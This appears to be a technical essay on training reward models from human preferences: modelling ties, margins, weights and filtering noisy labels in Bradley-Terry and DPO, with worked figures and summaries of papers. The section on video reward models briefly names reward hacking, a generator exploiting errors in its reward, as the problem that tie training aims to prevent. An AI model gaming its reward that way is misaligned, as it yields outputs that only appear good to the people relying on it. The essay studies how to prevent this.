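A reward gap of zero is right only if the responses are equally good. If the rater can't tell which one is better, the developer should leave the pair out or ask someone who knows more. If she can't compare the responses, zero gaps contradict her other preferences. Suppose she can't choose between a candid reply and a kind one that contains a typo, and still can't choose once the typo is corrected. Zero gaps would give all three texts the same score, but she prefers the corrected kind reply to the one with the typo.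 A reward model trained on all these labels would compromise by giving the correction too little reward. Scoring kindness and candour separately would avoid this, though someone would still have to decide how to weigh them.

### What a zero gap teaches

Developers often discard ties, losing evidence about which features matter. If the better answer in every pair with a clear winner is both more accurate and longer, a model that rewards length fits the labels as well as one that rewards accuracy. Ties between equally accurate answers of different lengths show that the second model is right, and training the reward model to score those answers equally removes the reward for length.

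A tie is less informative if the responses differ in several ways. When one answer is longer and the other friendlier, a tie may mean that neither difference matters to the rater, or that the two cancel out.

In DPO, training ties toward a zero gap also keeps the language model closer to the reference model it started from. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the ideal DPO model keeps the reference model's odds between two tied responses. If the reference model was three times as likely to write A as B, the trained model should be too.

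### Two models of ties

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with two older statistical models that give ties their own probability. In the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, the rater perceives the reward gap plus some random variation, and picks a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(gap − α),

P(B wins) = σ(−gap − α),

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) · P(A wins) · P(B wins), where ν = e^α.

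Setting ν to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, which has no ties. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which makes ν = 3 and α = 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). A and B then each win 25% of the time when their rewards are equal. If A's reward is higher by 1.10, A wins 50% of the time, B wins 10% and they tie 40%.

Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

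P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap) + 2ν e^(−gap/2)),

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−gap/2) · P(A wins).

Here ν = 0 gives Bradley-Terry, and ν = 1 makes equal responses tie half the time. With ν = 1, the chance that A wins is σ(gap/2)², as if the rater compared the responses twice, with half the gap each time, and declared a winner only if both comparisons agreed.

| Reward gap | Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 (A wins, tie, B wins) | Davidson, ν = 1 (A wins, tie, B wins) |
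|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1.10 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 40%, 46%, 13% |
| 3 | 87%, 11%, 2% | 67%, 30%, 3% |

Ties remain common at much wider gaps in Davidson's model than in the Rao-Kupper model. Davidson's model also keeps the Bradley-Terry odds of a win for A against a win for B. At a gap of 1.10, those odds are 3 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 in the Rao-Kupper model.

The right value of ν depends on the raters and the form. Under Rao-Kupper, equally good responses tie with probability (ν − 1) / (ν + 1), and ties become rarer as the gap widens. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* called 18% of pairs ties, so for them ν would have to be at least 1.44. A developer with enough human ties could estimate ν instead of assuming it is 3.

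### Dropping ties, training towards zero or modelling them

A developer can drop ties, give them a target of 0.5 in the ordinary loss, or use one of the tie models. Suppose A's true reward is 1.10 higher than B's and the developer has many judgments of the pair. The table shows the gap a reward model would learn under each treatment, depending on how raters produce ties.

| Treatment | Raters follow Rao-Kupper (ν = 3) | Raters follow Davidson (ν = 1) |
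|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| Target of 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Matching tie model | 1.10 | 1.10 |

In the Rao-Kupper column, dropping ties leaves five wins for A to every one for B, which exaggerates the gap between them. Training on ties with a target of 0.5 counts each tie as half a win for each response, so A's share is 70%, which understates the gap. Forcing raters to choose would also give 70% on average if they tossed a coin whenever they were indifferent.

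Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive this shortfall for any gap under the Rao-Kupper model. With ν = 3, small gaps shrink by about a quarter, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51. They consider this bias serious, but it seems fairly mild, since the order of the responses doesn't change and a developer can offset much of the shrinkage by lowering the drift penalty β.

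The choice matters more for pairs that nearly everyone calls a tie. If the developer drops these pairs, their reward gaps depend entirely on what the model has learned from clearer pairs. The other treatments pull the gaps towards zero. At a gap of 2, a single tie pulls with a strength of 0.67 under Rao-Kupper, 0.38 with a target of 0.5 and 0.23 under Davidson.

Recording ties also makes each judgment more informative. If two responses are equally good and raters follow Rao-Kupper with ν = 3, one judgment with a tie option gives as much information about the gap as two forced choices, because half of the forced choices are coin tosses.

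### Scales with a middle option

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the threshold idea to rating scales with "about the same" in the middle. In its model, a threshold separates each pair of neighbouring answers on the scale, and the rater gives the answer whose interval contains the difference she perceives. With three answers, this is the Rao-Kupper model.

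On a five-point scale with thresholds at 1.10 and 2.20 on either side of zero, a rater facing a reward gap of 1.10 in A's favour answers "A much better" 25% of the time, "A slightly better" 25%, "about the same" 40%, "B slightly better" 6% and "B much better" 4%. Training on "A slightly better" moves the gap towards 1.65, the middle of that answer's interval, so it narrows any wider gap. Ordinary training would treat the same answer as a win for A and always widen the gap.

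Training fits the thresholds together with the scores. If the model puts every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so they can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalising large thresholds. Their best method also makes the thresholds for A and B symmetric around zero. Asymmetric thresholds would mean that raters favour one side of the screen when the responses are equally good.

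The researchers trained three language models as reward models on each of two human-rated datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. On average, mirrored thresholds scored 78.5% on the RewardBench benchmark and 63.8% on the RM-Bench benchmark. The best of three methods with hand-picked settings scored 76.8% and 62.8%. Mirrored thresholds beat all three in only seven of the twelve comparisons, so the advantage is modest. Separate thresholds for the two directions did worse, at 75.1% and 60.1%.

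These results don't show how much the middle category contributed. The category is also defined to include both pairs whose responses are approximately equal and pairs where the rater is unsure which is better. The loss pulls the reward gap towards zero for both, although a zero gap is appropriate only for the equal pairs.

### Experiments with simulated ties

In 2024, Chen and colleagues knew of no substantial preference dataset that included human-labelled ties, so they generated their own pairs. A language model translated each source sentence 32 times, and an automatic quality metric scored the results. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The table shows the results on new Chinese–English translations with β = 0.1. The last two columns give the share of pairs that each model correctly classified as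 having a winner or being tied. The classification used Davidson's formula for the bottom row and Rao-Kupper's for the others.

| Training | Average gap, clear pairs | Standard deviation of gaps, tied pairs | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without ties | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO with a forced winner for ties | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
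| Rao-Kupper DPO | 2.9 | 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Davidson DPO | 4.6 | 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.9% |

DPO trained without ties did not learn indifference. It often assigned a probability close to 1 to one of two tied translations being better. Training on ties with one response labeled the winner shrank the reward gaps on clear and tied pairs alike, whereas models that allow for ties kept a reasonable gap on clear pairs and a much smaller one on tied pairs.

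In translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs with forced winners made DPO's output worse. The tie models, trained on the same pairs, performed about as well as DPO without ties and stayed closer to the reference model. In one summarisation test, a separate reward model scored the trained model's summary higher than a human-written one for 58.6% of prompts with forced winners, 68.0% with Rao-Kupper and 68.8% with Davidson. Reversing the forced winners gave 60.9%, which is not clearly different from 58.6% with only 256 prompts. This would be expected if those labels were arbitrary.

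In the experiments, modelling ties worked better than forcing a winner, but Chen and colleagues did not test a target of 0.5, which is simpler and would also avoid arbitrary winners. The simulated ties may also differ from human ones. For the summaries, they used the pairs that an earlier DPO model separated least, and people might have had clear preferences about some of them.

Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models as simulated raters to find ties in Anthropic's HH dataset. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 72B labelled 3,553, so what counted as a tie depended on the model. The researchers then trained Pythia-2.8B with Rao-Kupper DPO (ν = 5) and with ordinary DPO. Rao-Kupper DPO did better as the share of ties in the training data rose, and did best when every pair was a tie.

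That last result provides little evidence about learning from ties. DPO normally starts from the reference model, where every reward gap is zero and the tie loss is already at its lowest, so a model trained only on ties would never change. Its better performance suggests only that leaving a model alone is better than training it on forced choices between similar responses.

The same paper tries to correct for missing tie labels by adjusting the gap inside the ordinary loss. With this correction, Pythia-2.8B won 55.8% or 53.7% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO, depending on the judge. More accurate gaps are unlikely to be the reason, because the algorithm as written narrows the gaps further. In the Rao-Kupper example above, the true gap is 1.10, ordinary training gives 0.85, and this algorithm would give 0.65.

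*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared dropping ties with training on them at a target of 0.5, in a very different setting where models learned to predict what happens after each move in simple puzzles. A program compared pairs of predictions and declared a tie if both had the same error. The table gives the final prediction error (lower is better) when the researchers chose training examples uniformly and when they concentrated on those where the model was uncertain.

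| Puzzle | Uniform, ties dropped | Uniform, target of 0.5 | Uncertain cases, ties dropped | Uncertain cases, target of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sliding tiles | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Sokoban | 0.115 | 0.086 | 0.078 | 0.085 |

Neither treatment was consistently better, and most differences were within the margin of error, which suggests that a tie loss may not help much in every task. But no people were involved, and two equally inaccurate predictions can be wrong in different ways, so the result may not carry over to preferences between texts.

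### Ties in video reward models

Reward models for generated video use ties partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a generator exploits errors in the reward. In Lian, Zhong and colleagues' *SoliReward* (2025), raters judged each video separately as a pass or a fail on a criterion such as whether bodies were deformed. The researchers paired passing videos with failing ones as wins, and with each other as ties with a target of 0.5. Without the ties, one passing video could score far above another because of an irrelevant feature, which a generator would learn to produce. The ties brought the scores of passing videos closer together.

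The researchers did not treat two failing videos as a tie. One might show a slightly bent finger and the other a third arm, so training the model to score them equally would teach it to ignore a real difference. They criticise VideoAlign, an earlier reward model, for including such pairs. Passing videos can also differ in quality, and the raters never compared them directly. Treating them as tied makes sense if the developer only wants videos to pass, but it makes the model less likely to learn what separates an excellent video from a good one.

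*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that when training included easy comparisons between real and generated videos, a tie-aware loss kept widening the score gaps, and the model began to rely on superficial differences. Ties are unlikely to be the cause, because they pull scores together and only wins push them apart. The paper's final loss limits the gap on easy pairs and has no term for ties, so its reward model's high accuracy is not evidence for training on ties.

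### Noise correction magnifies chance imbalances

At a flip rate of 20%, noise correction puts the target 1.67 times as far from 50% as the observed share is. If the rater is indifferent, all of that distance is due to chance. The table shows what happens if she judges one pair ten times, choosing at random each time.

| Split, in either direction | Chance | Ordinary gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
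| 5–5 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 6–4 | 41% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 7–3 | 23% | 0.85 | 1.61 |
| 8–2 or more | 11% | 1.39 or more | infinite |

Over many similar pairs, the errors in the corrected targets still cancel on average, although this requires the usual 2.8 times as many judgments. Raters' habits do not cancel, and correction can amplify their effect. If indifferent raters click the longer answer 60% of the time, correction increases the reward gap in favour of length from 0.41 to 0.69.

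A tie button would reduce the problem by keeping many of the coin tosses out of the data.

### Do tie buttons invite low effort?

The usual objection to a tie button is that raters can press it to avoid reading. The training experiments above can't show whether this happens, because none compared the same raters with and without the button. The low share of ties in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the pairs were chosen to have large differences.

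Lian and colleagues similarly suggest that it is hard to give raters a common standard for when two videos are tied. Their five annotators agreed on 55% of comparisons and 77% of pass-or-fail judgments. The comparison form probably had at least four options, since the paper's chance-corrected score implies that random agreement would be only about 30%. Extra options lower raw agreement, but agreement on comparisons was still lower after correcting for chance (0.35 against 0.49). Options for ties or degrees of preference evidently did not remove the ambiguity.

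Without a tie button, a careless rater can still choose at random, and her choices then look like preferences. On average, random choices pull the reward gap between the two responses towards zero, just as ties with a target of 0.5 do, but with more variation.

A tie button does more harm if it makes otherwise careful raters lazy. Suppose that raters who have to choose would read both responses and prefer A 70% of the time. With a tie button, half of them press it without reading, and the other half still prefer A 70% of the time. Training on the ties with a target of 0.5 lowers A's share to 60% and the reward gap from 0.85 to 0.41. Dropping the ties keeps the gap at 0.85 but loses half the labels. It is therefore better to drop ties from raters who didn't read the responses, though genuine ties are worth keeping.

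A developer could check whether ties more often reflect indifference or low effort by randomly giving some raters a tie button and others a forced choice, and including some pairs with an obvious winner. Frequent ties on those pairs would suggest low effort. If ties occurred mainly on close pairs, and raters with the button spent as long reading as those without it, there would be much less reason to worry that raters use the button to avoid effort.

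## When do margins and weights help?

Even when a rater doesn't call a pair a tie, she may find one response only slightly better. A developer who knows the strength of the rater's preference can use it as a weight or a margin. A weight multiplies the pair's loss, so that strong preferences influence the reward model more than weak ones. With a margin m, the winner needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. The loss is −log σ(gap − m) when the rater picks A and −log σ(−gap − m) when she picks B, where gap is A's reward minus B's.

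Weighting a pair doesn't change its own best gap. If A wins 70% of judgments, a weight of 3 triples the slope of the loss at every gap, but the slope is still zero at a gap of 0.85. The weight matters because all pairs share one network. Suppose the network can't distinguish two pairs and must give them the same gap, but raters favour A 90% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. With equal weights, the best compromise is a predicted 75%, a gap of 1.10. If the first pair has three times the weight, it is 82.5%, a gap of 1.55.

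This holds only if every judgment of a pair has the same weight. Suppose seven judgments favour A slightly and three favour B strongly, and the developer gives the strong ones three times the weight. A then has 7/16 of the total weight, and the best gap is −0.25, in favour of B. A developer might want this because it accounts for how much people care, but the gap no longer predicts how often they pick A.

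A margin does change the best gap:

| Share of judgments for A | No margin | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.43 | 3.29 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

At a 70% share, a margin of 1 raises the best gap from 0.85 to 1.43, so the reward model predicts that A wins 81% of the time. A margin of 3 raises the prediction to 96%. On a pair that raters judge inconsistently, a margin therefore makes the model predict a more lopsided split than the votes show. The figures in the table are for margins that favour each vote's own winner. If the developer uses a soft label of 0.7 and a single margin of 1 in A's favour, the gap rises by the full margin, to 1.85.

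The Rao-Kupper model of ties uses the same expression for a win, with the tie threshold α in place of m. In that model, ties bring the scores back closer together, but the margin loss does not include ties.

When a pair has only one label, as most do, widening the gap always lowers the loss, with or without a margin. The margin changes how strongly training widens the gap. At a gap of 2, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is 0.12 with no margin, 0.27 with a margin of 1 and 0.73 with a margin of 3. In an ordinary dataset, a margin therefore works partly like a weight whose effect lasts until the gap is well past m.

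### Asking raters how strong their preference is

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked raters to pick the better response and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better or unsure". The weakest rating had a margin of 0, and the strongest had a margin of 1 in one version and 3 in another. Meta found that margins made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses were clearly different.

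The ratings seem to reflect real differences between responses. The final helpfulness model predicted 80.7% of the "significantly better" choices, 67.5% of the "better" choices, 60.9% of the "slightly better" choices and 54.7% of those in the weakest category. Raters also agreed with one another more often when the responses were more distinct.

But a margin of 0 is a poor way to handle choices that are nearly coin tosses, because it leaves the ordinary loss in place, which still widens the reward gap on every such pair. If the real choice probability were 54.7%, the right gap would be only 0.19. The real probability may be somewhat higher, because 54.7% is the model's accuracy, which its own mistakes lower.

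Meta later dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin helped less as the data grew. This would make sense if the margin mainly makes up for scarce data. In a large dataset, raters' strong preferences appear as one-sided labels across many similar pairs, so ordinary training widens the reward gaps for those pairs anyway.

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 sort pairs from the HH dataset into the same four categories. Training with the resulting margins raised accuracy slightly, from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH test set and from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had annotated.

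They also propose a margin that needs no strength ratings. It equals the average reward gap in the current training batch and applies only to pairs whose own gap is below that average. This seems risky with inconsistent labels, because those pairs include the close calls and the labels that the model contradicts. If the average gap is 1 and is treated as a constant, the push on a pair with a gap of zero rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and the push on a pair with a flipped label and a gap of −2 rises from 0.88 to 0.95.

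### Using other reward models to estimate strength

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same HH pairs, shuffled differently each time. They measured the strength of each preference by the gap between the reward scores of the chosen and rejected responses, averaged across the ten models. The average gap was 0.0027 for one pair in which a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen reply asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the rejected reply asked what kind of program they were looking for.

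The average gap was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models tended to prefer the response the rater had rejected, even though they had trained on the rater's label. The researchers then sorted the validation pairs by average gap, divided them into groups of 500 and asked GPT-4 to label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the pairs in the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of those in the group with the lowest gaps. The average gap is therefore useful for finding close calls and suspicious labels, at least judging by GPT-4's labels.

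Using the average gap as a margin worked less well. It improved the reward model overall, but the model still learned the wrong labels. Its accuracy on the original validation set peaked after about 4,500 steps, and its accuracy on pairs labelled by GPT-4 fluctuated. When Wang and colleagues used the reward models for reinforcement learning without a drift penalty, the language model eventually drifted rapidly and erratically from its starting point with the margin alone, as it did with the ordinary loss. Training was more stable when they also flipped or smoothed the suspicious labels.

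A small calculation suggests why the margin wasn't enough. If the average gap for a pair is −2, the margin is also −2. At a reward gap of −2, this reduces the push towards the recorded winner from 0.88 to 0.50, but the push is still in the wrong direction if the label is wrong. Flipping the label reverses it. (The formula as printed in the paper puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. This is presumably a misprint.)

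The ten models can also share mistakes, since they learned from the same labels. If raters tend to favour longer answers out of habit, all ten models will learn this, and the margins will then push the reward model to favour longer answers even more strongly.

### Comparing one preference with another

People may find it easier to compare the strength of two preferences than to put a number on either. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing an annotator two preference pairs and asking which preference is stronger. The reward model's current score gap on the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one. The method treats the margin as a constant during each training step, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. It also caps the margin and calculates it from a slowly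 changing copy of the model to keep training stable.

The researchers tested the method with DPO on Llama-3.2-3B and the UltraFeedback dataset, whose responses have AI-generated scores. A larger score difference meant a stronger preference. In one version, every pair served as the stronger preference equally often, while in the other they matched pairs at random. They also tried using the score difference directly, as a margin and as a weight. The last column gives the share of prompts on which UltraRM, a separate reward model, scored the trained model's response higher than ordinary DPO's.

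| Training method | Test accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, equal use | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random matching | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% |

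Margins and weights based on the same scores were about equally accurate, but margins produced better responses. In a second experiment, with 5,000 pairs and GPT-4.1-mini comparing the preferences, weights were more accurate (64.0% against 61.3%), but margins again had a higher win rate (56.9% against 50.7%). Random matching had the highest win rate, at 62.2%.

Models trained with margins might win more often because margins widen the gaps, which in DPO moves the language model further from the reference model. Lowering the drift penalty β would do the same. If so, the models could win more often without representing anyone's preferences more accurately, which fits the lower accuracy in the second experiment. Finding the best β for each method separately would test this explanation. UltraRM is also an imperfect judge here. It was trained on UltraFeedback too, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini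 on only 69% of 512 prompts.

Random matching combines a margin with a weight. Only the stronger of two matched pairs affects the training step, so a pair at the 90th percentile of strength affects training about nine times as often as one at the 10th. A version that used all pairs equally often had a lower win rate, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on weak preferences. That version classified weak preferences more accurately and strong ones less accurately.

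Neither experiment had people compare the strength of two preferences. A human annotator would have to read four responses for each comparison, and might be no more consistent about which preference is stronger than about which response is better. The method also relies on the original choices being right, since its loss only widens the reward gap in favour of the recorded winner.

### Ranking pairs by response time or agreement

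*ResponseRank* uses only the order of preference strengths. It groups similar comparisons, such as one annotator's judgments of texts of similar length, and ranks them within the group. If response time is the measure of strength, the fastest choice ranks first. The method then trains the reward gaps to follow that order, with an imaginary comparison at the bottom whose gap is always zero. For a strong preference with gap g₁ and a weak one with gap g₂, the loss is

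−log[e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1)] − log[e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)].

With only one comparison in the group, the ranking loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With two, it can narrow the reward gap on the weaker pair, which a positive margin can't do. If both gaps are 2, ordinary training widens each with a gradient of magnitude 0.12. The ranking loss widens the stronger pair's gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.53 and narrows the weaker pair's with one of 0.35.

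The method improved accuracy in simulations where faster choices indicated stronger preferences. With 50 training comparisons, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.8% when choices followed Bradley-Terry, and from 76.3% to 77.7% when a drift-diffusion model generated both choices and response times. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B reward models on MultiPref, using one of its four human judgments per pair as the label, and tested them on RewardBench 2. The scores are averages over 30 runs.

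| Measure of strength | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random ranking | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Annotator's own rating (slight or clear) | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times were no better than a random ranking. The paper suggests that the recorded times were misleading because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. The annotators' own ratings did not clearly improve on Bradley-Terry (p = 0.41), partly because a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one that had a different rating.

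Agreement gave a clear improvement, but it used four judgments of each pair, while the Bradley-Terry model used only one. The measure also gave a clear preference twice the weight of a slight one, so it combined agreement with the annotators' own ratings. It does not show whether any one annotator would repeat her choice.

### Does retest agreement measure strength?

Retest agreement is a reasonable measure of strength if raters contradict themselves mainly when the reward gap is small. Under Bradley-Terry without slips, the choice probability for the preferred response is

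p = ½ + ½ √(2 × agreement − 1).

Agreement of 58% corresponds to a gap of 0.85, 68% to 1.39 and 82% to 2.20. In the three-day retest, agreement of 74% on "much better" choices and 59% on "slightly better" choices would imply gaps of about 1.70 and 0.88, though the difference between them could be due to chance.

A developer can use this to decide whether margins are needed. Suppose raters repeat their choices 68% of the time on a certain kind of pair and show no sign of slipping. The reward model's gaps on such pairs should typically be about 1.39. If they are much smaller, perhaps because training stopped early, a margin could help. If they are already that wide, a margin would make the model overconfident.

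For a single pair of responses, agreement can be calculated from the vote share, so it adds no information. When ten votes split seven to three, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of votes match, whatever the reason for the split. A developer who uses a soft label of 0.7 and also sets a margin based on agreement is therefore using the same evidence twice.

Agreement is a misleading measure of preference strength if some raters take more care than others. Suppose two raters would each choose A 90% of the time if they never slipped. The first never does, so she gives the same answer twice 82% of the time. The second records the opposite of her choice in 20% of her answers, so she agrees with herself only 62% of the time. The formula gives gaps of 2.20 and 1.05, although their preferences are equally strong. Under the drift-diffusion model, response times could in principle separate caution from preference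 strength. Comparing agreement only within each rater's answers is simpler, but it still fails if a rater reads some pairs more carefully than others.

It also fails if a trivial difference is easy to see. Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake. A rater might choose the correct one 99% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 4.60. When two answers differ only in their advice, she might choose the better one just 75% of the time, a gap of 1.10, because advice is hard to evaluate. If the gaps add up, she should choose the answer with better advice only 3% of the time when it contains the spelling mistake, but few people care that much about spelling. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training has this problem too, but margins that increase with agreement make it worse because they widen the gap for the spelling mistake most.

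Finally, a strong judgment may depend on context. A rater might always choose the brief answer after reading several long ones, but the thorough answer after reading several one-line replies. Retesting her in the same context would suggest a very strong preference, while retesting her in varying contexts could make her look indifferent, even though she never found the choice difficult.

### Should margins or weights increase with agreement?

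Under the noise reading, margins that increase with agreement widen the wrong gaps. Slips narrow the learned gap most where raters are least reliable, but these margins widen it least there. Weights make more sense if they reflect each rater's reliability. When the two responses are close, a label from a rater who slips 10% of the time carries about four times as much information as one from a rater who slips 30% of the time. A developer who knows each rater's flip rate doesn't need a separate weight, because the exact random-flip loss can use that rate and already gives the more reliable rater's label a larger gradient (0.4 against 0.2 at a gap of zero).

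If low agreement reflects indifference, reducing the margin is right but isn't enough, because an arbitrary label still pushes the scores apart. A small weight weakens both this push and the evidence that the scores should be equal. A target of 0.5 with a normal weight keeps that evidence.

If raters construct their preferences while answering, the developer should measure agreement across several frames before increasing any margin. High agreement across frames is much better evidence of a lasting preference than high agreement within one. Low agreement across frames doesn't mean the choice was unimportant to the rater, so giving it a small weight can be a mistake. For example, if raters waver between kindness and candour but always notice spelling mistakes, weighting by agreement would make the reward model learn more about spelling and less about how to answer a grieving user.

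## Should pairs or raters with low agreement be removed?

Removing a pair from the training set is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Developers can ask people to judge each pair again and drop the pairs on which the answers differ. They can also use a trained model's scores to drop pairs whose two responses score about the same, or labels that favor the lower-scoring response. Or they can drop every label from raters who often contradict themselves.

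### Keeping only repeated choices

Suppose again that raters have a firm preference about every pair and make independent mistakes in 20% of their judgments, so their retest agreement is 68%. If a developer collects two judgments of each pair and keeps only the pairs where the judgments match, 68% of the pairs remain. Both judgments are wrong for 4% of all pairs, so 0.04 / 0.68 = 5.9% of the remaining pairs have the wrong label, compared with 20% before filtering.

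Dropping the split pairs loses no information in this case. A rater who prefers A chooses each response once with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and so does a rater who prefers B, so a split is no evidence of which response she prefers. The drawback of asking twice is that the second judgment could have labeled a new pair. The table compares three ways to use 10,000 judgments. The last column uses the factor from Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound, by which n labels with error rate ε are about as useful as n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones.

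| Plan | Pairs kept | Wrong labels | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment per pair | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Two per pair, splits dropped | 3,400 | 5.9% | 2,650 |
| Two per pair, a third to settle splits | 4,310 | 10.4% | 2,700 |

On this measure, single judgments are better than labelling each pair twice and dropping the pairs whose labels disagree. If the flip rate is constant, they are better by a factor of twice the retest agreement (1.36 here), so the advantage disappears only when the labels are random.

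Double labelling becomes the better choice if new pairs are scarce. With only 10,000 pairs available, judging each one twice and dropping those where the two judgments disagree gives the equivalent of 5,300 clean labels, compared with 3,600 from judging each one once. Double labelling also looks better if the network is likely to memorise individual labels, a risk the bound does not take into account.

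### What the split pairs contain

Now suppose that raters have firm preferences on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 64%. The filter again keeps 68% of the pairs, but 32 of every 68 it keeps are coin tosses that happened to match. A developer who assumes that all disagreement comes from slips would think 94% of the remaining labels were right, when 47% of them are arbitrary. The raters were indifferent on every pair the filter removed, and keeping those pairs with a target of 0.5 would have preserved that information.

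Filtering also exaggerates preferences that really are probabilistic. If a rater picks A 70% of the time and makes no mistakes, she picks A twice in 49% of cases and B twice in 9%. Among the pairs of this kind that the filter keeps, A is the choice in 49 / 58 = 84%, and the reward gap is 1.69 instead of 0.85. Requiring two matching answers squares the odds, which doubles every gap. A developer can offset this by doubling the drift penalty β. The filter also increases the share of clear pairs in the dataset, because it keeps 58% of pairs with a choice probability of 0.7 and 90% of those with 0.95.

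If raters construct their preferences while answering, the effect of removing pairs with inconsistent answers depends on how the developer repeats the question. Suppose a rater always picks A under one wording but picks it 40% of the time under another. Asking her twice in the first wording keeps every pair, and asking twice in the second keeps 52%. Asking once in each wording keeps 40%, all labelled A, because her answers match only when she picks A both times. The filter then removes all the evidence that she leans towards B under the second wording.

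### Filtering out pairs with small reward gaps

Repeated judgments are expensive, so developers often use a model to decide which pairs to keep. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early controlled test of this approach. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, used it to label pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot replies, and introduced errors in one of three ways:

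- They flipped every label with the same probability.
- They drew each label from a Bradley-Terry model based on the true rewards, with a temperature that controlled how random the choices were.
- They added a normally distributed error to each response's reward and labelled the higher total as the winner.

The table shows how often a label would be wrong at different true reward gaps, calculated from the settings that gave a 20% overall error rate on the summaries.

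| True reward gap | Uniform flips | Bradley-Terry choices | Errors in the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 44% | 46% |
| 1.39 | 20% | 18% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 3% | 9% |

Gao and colleagues then kept only the pairs whose confidence, the sigmoid of the true reward gap, exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removed nothing, so the filter evidently depended on the size of the gap and not on whether the label was right. A threshold of 0.8 removed every pair with a gap below 1.39, which was more than half of the data.

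Filtering consistently improved the results of training a 770-million-parameter model with DPO when errors were concentrated on close pairs. It did not help when labels were flipped uniformly, because the remaining labels were wrong just as often and there were fewer of them. A threshold of 0.99, which requires a gap of at least 4.60, made the results worse for every type of error because it left so little data.

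These results probably show the method at its best, because the filter used the true rewards, whereas a developer would have to use a model trained on imperfect labels. The measure of success also favours filtering. Gao and colleagues counted how often the trained model's response had a higher true reward than the starting model's, however small the difference, so their test could not detect exaggerated reward gaps. Bradley-Terry choices at a temperature of 1 are also not errors under DPO's assumptions, which include exactly this variation in labels.

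They found that, at the same overall error rate, all three types of error lowered the win rate by similar amounts, which counts against the idea that errors on close pairs are relatively harmless. When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points reduced the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. Increasing the drift penalty or the dropout rate (the share of network units that training switches off at random) did not solve the problem.

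### Dropping or reversing labels that a model contradicts

A filter can find uniform flips if it uses the label as well as the gap. The loss is 0.02 when a reward model gives the recorded winner a probability of 98%, 0.69 at 50%, and 3.91 at 2%. Dropping the pairs with the highest losses therefore first removes pairs whose labels contradict the model's predictions, then close pairs.

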